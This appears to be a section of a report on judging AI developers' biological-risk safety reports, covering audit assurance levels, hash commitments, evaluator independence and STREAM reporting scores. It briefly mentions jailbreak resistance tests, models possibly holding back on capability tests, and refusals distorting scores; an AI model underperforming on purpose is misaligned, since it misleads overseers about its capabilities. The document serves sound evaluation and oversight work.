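Readers also need a way to compare audits of different depth, such as a week spent reading documents and a year spent inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

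Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because auditors at that level use more non-public information and rely less on company statements. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, including METR and Transluce, and would benefit from greater demand for audits, but they make modest claims about what auditors can do today.

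In the invented example, a reviewer who receives 20 chat records from stage 3 can check whether the scores match the answers. To find out whether the developer ran the study twice and sent the better set, the reviewer would need to search the developer's own systems for other runs. An attestation should state which of these checks the reviewer made, whether or not it uses the AAL labels.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those conditions change. For instance, the agency's agreement about stage 3 might lapse if the developer gave the model new tools.

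### Checking by later disclosure

In cybersecurity, the public can sometimes check withheld evidence after a delay. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) describes a workshop where Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, argued that finding flaws in AI systems is very similar to finding them in software. An official from the US cybersecurity agency CISA wanted the two kinds of flaw handled together.

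Delaying publication of the details creates a problem for a developer that wants credit for a finding now. Help Net Security reported, for example, that OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox. Publishing the details at once would have helped attackers. But if a developer announces only a number, sceptics may suspect that it doesn't have the details yet and will fill them in later.

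A cryptographic hash can remove that suspicion. A hash function converts any text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. SHA-256, a common hash function, converts "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its code, or to find two texts with the same code.

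A developer could use it as follows:

1. It writes a full description of the flaw, including how the model found it.
2. It adds a long string of random characters to the end of the text.
3. It computes the hash of the whole text, including the random string.
4. It publishes the hash somewhere that records the date and that it cannot alter later.
5. It sends the description privately to the software's maker and waits for a fix.
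6. Once most users have the fix, it publishes the original text and the random string.
7. Anyone can now compute the hash and compare it with the one published earlier.

The random string prevents an attacker from guessing the hidden text. Without it, an attacker who knew the four likely names for stage 3 could hash each one and look for a match. A random string of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

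If the codes match, the developer must have had that exact text by the date of the hash. The match does not show that the text is true, because a developer can also hash a false statement. Outsiders can confirm that a reported software flaw existed by testing the old version of the program, but they cannot tell from the hash whether the AI model or an employee found it.

A developer could also cheat by publishing many hashes and revealing the contents of only the convenient ones. Five yes-or-no predictions, for instance, have 32 possible sets of answers. A developer that hashed all 32 could later reveal the correct set and appear to have predicted every answer. To prevent this, developers should announce how many hashes they have published and what each covers, and account for any whose contents they never reveal.

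### Why biology is different

The method works only if the details eventually become safe to publish, and biological details rarely do. A software company can send a fix to every user, but human biology and chemistry can't be changed that way. A technique that gets a novice through stage 3 today may work just as well in twenty years. Vaccines and stricter checks by suppliers can reduce the danger, but they take time and seldom reach everyone. The developer can train its model to refuse such questions, but answers it has already given would still be useful to an attacker.

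Exceptions include a jailbreak that the developer has since blocked in every available version of the model, or a detail that others have already published. In most other cases, the developer could publish a hash of the stage 3 answers but could never reveal the answers themselves.

A hash can still help even if the public never sees the text. The developer could print the hash of its unredacted report in the public version, and the agency could include the same hash in its attestation. If a court or another regulator later obtained the report, it could check that the developer had supplied the text the agency read. This would work only if the developer kept the exact file, since changing a single comma would change the hash.

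The developer could also hash each part of its record separately, with a different random string for each. It might reveal the analysis plan and the scores within weeks, if neither identified the stage. It could reveal the stage names if the review committee later released them, and keep the model's answers secret indefinitely. The public could then confirm, for example, that the developer had set its 20-point threshold before it published the results.

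### Dependence on developers

An evaluator that upsets a developer may not be invited back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between the two, with possible conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. METR's account of its four-company study gives direct evidence of this pressure. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced the silent exit option and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness lets readers take the pressure into account, but a less open evaluator under the same pressure might not disclose it.

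Written standards can only partly protect evaluators' independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard does not expressly bar control by a competitor and cannot stop the promise of future access from influencing a current evaluation. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces ties between the Forum's twelve members, AI companies and a group of charities. These gaps and ties show how bias could arise, but they do not show that any evaluator changed a result.

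The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. An evaluator that meets these conditions could still hope for another contract from the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have assessed, similar to the one-year rule for some US bank examiners.

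Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. An evaluator's income would then depend less on any one company, but still on the industry as a whole. The fund would not help an evaluator whose access a developer had cut off.

### Few reviewers and little time

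Few organisations can do this work, and embedded assessments may take their staff away from testing models before release. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical because so few people have the expertise. The shortage is probably worse for biological evaluations, where a reviewer may need to understand both AI testing and laboratory work and have permission to see hazardous material. A team from several organisations could combine these skills, but each extra person who learns the name of stage 3 increases the risk of a leak.

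A short review can easily miss scoring errors. Suppose the developer in the invented example scored 5 of its 80 chat records wrongly. A reviewer who rechecks 10 randomly chosen records has about a 50% chance of finding at least one error. Rechecking 30 raises the chance to about 91%. An attestation should therefore give both the number of records the reviewer checked and the number it could have seen.

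The length and timing of a review also matter. METR had two weeks between receiving the draft report on Claude Opus 4.6 and sending back its own draft review. By the time METR finished its final review, the model had been in public use for weeks, so the review could not have affected the decision to release it. METR said those weeks, which passed without a major incident, made it more confident in its conclusion. SecureBio reports how long it had access to a model and, if the time was too short, how that probably affected its judgement.

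### Reviewers who think like the developer

More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a problem, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. If they always miss the same problems, the chance is still 30%. In the invented example, three AI researchers might accept the proxy task for stage 3 because it looks technically demanding, while a laboratory scientist would see that it leaves out the hardest part.

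In an extreme case, a later Anthropic risk report included a review by Claude Mythos 5, which had access to the company's internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a review could catch inconsistencies that a person would take months to find. But Anthropic trained the model, so the review may repeat the company's blind spots and cannot count as an independent attestation. METR had already advised Anthropic to use several different AI models for its important internal checks, ideally with people verifying their judgements.

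The design of a review can also build in the developer's assumptions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. This gives the reviewer a definite question, but a developer that never claims anything about stage 4 might not be asked about it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria. METR did something similar when it told Anthropic that the company's case relied on the unstated assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at a large scale with weaker safeguards.

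The AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends that developers use several evaluators with different expertise and encourage them to publish their disagreements. For stage 3, a virologist might accept the proxy while a statistician doubts the size of the effect. Both could explain their views without naming the stage, and the public would learn more from their disagreement than from a joint statement that the evaluation was sound.

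## Judging a finished report

Most readers will never see the withheld parts of a model report, and many reports include no attestation from someone who has. Readers can still check what the developer's main claim is based on and whether safety is a believable reason for any omissions.

### A reading procedure

1. Find the claim about the pathway. It should identify who might cause harm, how, and what help the model gives. "We consider the model safe to release" is a decision, so look for the claim behind it.
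2. Trace the claim to the stage the developer tested. A result at one stage supports a claim about that stage, and about the whole pathway only if the stage is a bottleneck.
3. List what is missing, using the STREAM criteria as a prompt. Start with the gaps that could reverse the claim.
4. Ask of each gap whether hazard could explain it.

The second step often narrows a claim. For example, the experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra found it weak at open-ended threat ideation. That result concerns inventing new threats, so a reader can infer very little from it about how much the model would help a novice reproduce a known one.

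What a result shows also depends on the type of test. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the plan for an international group of biological evaluators, separates capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies, and notes that none of them directly measures biological risk. A low score with the safeguards on is evidence about the safeguards, not about the model's ability. A high score on a knowledge test may indicate little added risk if people still lack the materials, hands-on skill or laboratory access they would need.

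The fourth step is to consider whether the missing fact would help an attacker. Learning that 20 people took part, or that experts averaged 22%, would not bring anyone closer to a weapon, so safety is almost never a reason to leave out a sample size, interval or baseline. The same is true of the model's settings. NTI notes that changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can alter its score, yet developers do not always report which they used.

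Readers can also check whether any developer has published the same kind of fact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for its tests of resistance to jailbreaks, including biological ones, so a developer would struggle to argue that intervals are too dangerous to publish.

Hazard is a believable reason for a report to leave out sample answers, some elicitation methods and the names of stages. The reader should look for a stated reason and an attestation for those omissions. If the report has neither, the missing evidence doesn't count for or against the claim.

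Readers should also note which version of a report they have. The GPT-6 Astra card gained six change-log entries in its first four weeks, and one corrected health scores from a misconfigured test.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues scored every chemical and biological benchmark in three model reports against STREAM. For most tests, two of the three authors scored independently and wrote down their reasons, then all three met to settle the differences, deciding a few by majority vote. They also sent their scores to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

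| Report | Released | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

Together, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including 8 fully, and did not meet the other 7. (The total is 23 instead of 28, apparently because five of STREAM's criteria are alternatives to others.) These figures use the best score for each criterion from any test in any report, and individual tests usually did far worse.

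*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a different kind of document, 12 companies' policies for managing severe risks. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%, but a company that followed its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%.

The gaps in the spring reports are easier to judge because all three developers used versions of one test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. The risk of revealing hazardous details can't explain any of these omissions, because in each case another developer had published the missing item for much the same test.

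Reed and colleagues draw attention to three of the seven criteria that no report met:

- Sample questions. A single redacted question would largely avoid both hazard and contamination, and OpenAI had already redacted questions in this way in its 2024 study.
- Full elicitation details. Developers may have held these back to avoid helping attackers or competitors. For such cases the authors recommend an attestation.
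- Falsification conditions, meaning the results that would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" of its own, but neither explained how the results would combine to change the risk rating.

The risk of revealing hazardous details does little to justify the third gap. It is more likely that companies prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole and do not want to be bound by a rule. The paper accepts that preference and asks only for an indicative set of results, published in advance, which the developer could later revise.

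These findings describe reporting as of spring 2025. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it, and the authors chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available. The scorers had helped write the standard, so they understood it well but were not neutral about its value. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

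### How an easier format hid a difference

The virology test also shows how a fully reported score can mislead. OpenAI's o3 report used a single-answer format, in which o1 and o3 tied at 59%. In the harder format that SecureBio recommends, o3 led by nine points.

In the easier format, a model that has learned one part of a solution can get the same mark as one that has learned all of it. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier test may no longer have been able to separate strong models. That is plausible, though 59% seems a low score for that to happen. The results in OpenAI's report also came from an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

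A careful reader would also want an interval for the nine-point gap. Meta later ran 101 text-only questions from the test on four models and got intervals of about 6 to 8 points on either side of each score. On a test of that size, a nine-point gap between two models could be due to chance.

OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But OpenAI did not explain that the choice might hide an improvement. It gave that kind of explanation for the laboratory protocols test in the same report, so it evidently saw no danger in doing so.

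### Reports from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a similar scoring of newer reports. Developers seem to have made progress on elicitation details and thresholds, but this is based on an informal reading of material from three newer reports, not a score under the full rubric.

Meta's May 2026 report on its Code World Model lists the system prompt, temperature, reasoning level and maximum answer length for each model it tested. Reuel and colleagues found that most public results lack such settings. Meta's report also gives intervals for the models' scores and describes two threats: weaker biological and chemical weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and more destructive biological weapons in the hands of experts.

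Meta's private test of laboratory protocols shows how much a developer can explain without naming a dangerous organism. Specialists chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones. They wrote 60 protocols for acquiring, producing and scaling up each organism, including variants for different methods and conditions. These protocols were the basis for 400 multiple-choice questions. The section on this test has no sample question, which might be because of the hazard, but it also has no human scores, and hazard doesn't explain that omission.

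The main claim is that Meta's model "consistently performs at or below" the level of similar open models, so releasing it is unlikely to add to the danger. "Consistently" is too strong, because the results include an exception. On BioLP-Bench, a public test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, Meta's model scored 17.7% and Qwen3-Coder scored 12.5%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the gap of 5.2 points has an interval of roughly 2 to 9, so it is probably real. The conclusion still holds, because another open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 25% on the same test and anyone can already download it.

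The same report shows why a reader has to examine the numbers and not just check that they are there. Its tables give human experts' scores on three SecureBio tests as 33%, 31% and 22%, each with a margin of ±0.0. No sample of people produces a result that exact, so the zeros are presumably placeholders. Comparing a model with these experts also needs care because, SecureBio says, experts often answer only a subset of the questions. Meta explains that on one of the tests they answered questions in their own field. A model that matches their score across the whole test can therefore handle a wider range of questions than any one of them.

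OpenAI's documentation for GPT-Rosalind-6, its restricted biology model, is more specific about thresholds. Infobae reports that OpenAI kept the model's High capability rating because the model passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests once OpenAI counted refusals as correct. This is close to the falsification condition that was missing in 2025, but a complete one would also specify whether passing only two tests would have lowered the rating.

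OpenAI also disclosed that it scored the model's hazardous biological knowledge using the most common answer from 32 attempts. This can change the score a lot. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the most common of 32 answers will be right about 87% of the time. A reader who did not know about the 32 attempts would overestimate how often the model answers correctly when asked once.

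In the GPT-6.2 system card passages that Turner reproduces, OpenAI explains why it ran each test. In one test, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open routes to harm that are hard to anticipate. It measures each method's accuracy separately from its novelty, so a reader can tell whether a novel method is also useful.

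The card withholds the findings of the threat-ideation exercise and gives the reason. The hazard of publishing them plausibly explains the omission, but it would not justify withholding how many hours the experts spent or how many attempts they made. Readers need those numbers to judge a conclusion that the model is weak.

Falling scores also need an explanation. thezvi points out that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on one group of OpenAI's biology tests, and wants more curiosity about results like this. A newer model might be worse at a task, or it might have refused more often or held back. A developer can usually discuss these possibilities without revealing anything hazardous.

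Refusals can distort comparisons even when evaluators try to correct for them. On two of its tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but scored higher than a newer model on the ones they answered. One of these tests has 200 questions, so a model that refused 90% of them would have answered only 20, possibly the easiest. Readers should look for the number of questions answered as well as the corrected score.

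### Scoring an invented report

Suppose the developer in the running example publishes this account:

> We studied one route by which a novice could cause severe biological harm with a known pathogen. The novice would need practical laboratory skill, so we divided the route into four stages and set a harmless practical task for each, simpler than the real work. At each stage, 20 novices used version 3.1 of the model with a search engine, and 20 used a search engine alone. We recruited people with no laboratory training through advertisements and assigned them at random. They had up to four weeks for each task and earned a bonus for passing. Those using the model had four hours of training in it. We switched off its safeguards, and it refused no requests. Two outside biologists set the pass mark for each task. Two others judged the results without knowing who had used the model, and agreed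 on 154 of 160. The model raised the success rate by 30 percentage points at one stage, and we found no significant difference at the others. Before the study, we had decided that a rise of 20 points at any stage would be concerning and that we would then add filters, so we are releasing the model with filters that block help on this route. Our safety team had ten days to review the results, and nobody disagreed. We have withheld the stage names, the tasks and the participants' chats because they could show attackers where the model is useful. A government agency has read them and confirms that the tasks are fair tests of the skills required.

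STREAM covers benchmarks, so its scoring must be adapted somewhat for an uplift study. The table treats the participants without the model as the human baseline. People judged the results, so 23 criteria apply.

| Criteria | What the report provides | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The actor, the type of pathogen, the skill, and a warning that the tasks are simplified | 1 of 1 |
| Score thresholds | 20 points at any stage, set in advance | 1 of 1 |
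| Sample task and answer | Withheld, with a reason and an attestation | 1 of 1 |
| Number of tasks; format and scoring | Four practical tasks, each passed or failed | 2 of 2 |
| Origin of the pass mark | Outside biologists set it, but nobody seems to have checked it | 0.5 of 1 |
| Graders; grading process; agreement | Two biologists, unaware of the groups, who agreed on 96% of results | 3 of 3 |
| Model version; safeguards | Version 3.1, with safeguards off and no refusals | 2 of 2 |
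| Elicitation methods | Hours of training, but not what the training covered or which tools the model had | 0.5 of 1 |
| Scores | A difference at one stage, with no success rates | 0.5 of 1 |
| Uncertainty | No interval | 0 of 1 |
| Results under other conditions | None | 0 of 1 |
| Baseline participants; their working conditions | Recruitment, experience, time, tools and bonus | 2 of 2 |
| Baseline scores | None | 0 of 1 |
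| Overall conclusion | Tied to the result at one stage | 1 of 1 |
| What would have changed the conclusion | A clear rule, but no statement on whether anyone outside the company had registered it | 0.5 of 1 |
| Forecast | None | 0 of 1 |
| Time for review; disagreements | Ten days; none | 2 of 2 |
| Total | | 17 of 23 |

The developer was justified in withholding the tasks and chats because they could direct an attacker to the affected stage, the developer disclosed and explained the omission in the report, and an outside body has read the withheld material. Readers can't judge the tasks themselves, but they have some reason to trust them.

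Leaving out the success counts was not justified. A rise of 30 percentage points in groups of 20 could mean that successes went from 0 to 6, from 4 to 10, or from 14 to 20. In the first case, the stage seemed impossible without the model, while in the last, most people could already pass without it. These cases call for different levels of concern, but readers can't tell from the published account which one occurred.

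If the developer objects that exact counts could help readers identify the stage, it could give a rough baseline, such as "fewer than half", but it would also have to round the interval. With a 30-point difference and groups of this size, an interval of 2 to 58 points fits only two pairs of counts: 4 and 10, or 10 and 16. An interval of "roughly 0 to 60 points" would not reveal the counts.

If readers could infer nothing about the stage from the counts, the developer could publish the counts with the exact interval. That would earn another half point for scores and a full point each for uncertainty and baseline scores, raising the total from 17 to 19.5.

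### What a high score leaves open

The report would still score 17 if the task at stage 3 left out the hardest part of the real work and the agency failed to notice, because STREAM grades only the reporting. Stelling and colleagues list the same limitation for their scores of safety frameworks, which record whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. Full reporting can show that two results differ because the evaluators used different systems or procedures, but, as NTI explains, it cannot establish that two tests measure the same ability.

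Careful scorers can also disagree. In the invented report, a strict scorer might take off half a point because "outside biologists" might not know the relevant field, and another half because the agency vouched for the tasks but not for the developer's reading of the chats. A more generous scorer might give full marks for elicitation because participants wrote their own prompts and there was little more to describe. The total could then range from 16 to 17.5.

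Reed and colleagues used a detailed rubric and still found some subjective judgement unavoidable. They expect reasonable people to dispute some of their scores, so small differences between reports are a poor basis for ranking developers. The written reasons for the scores are more useful than the total, because a reader who disagrees with a reason can change that score and see how much the total changes.

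Readers who agree on every score may still make different decisions. NTI plans an exercise in which evaluators use the same finding to decide on safeguards and release. It wants to learn whether their answers differ because they interpret the evidence differently, assume different threats, or follow different rules about how much risk to accept.
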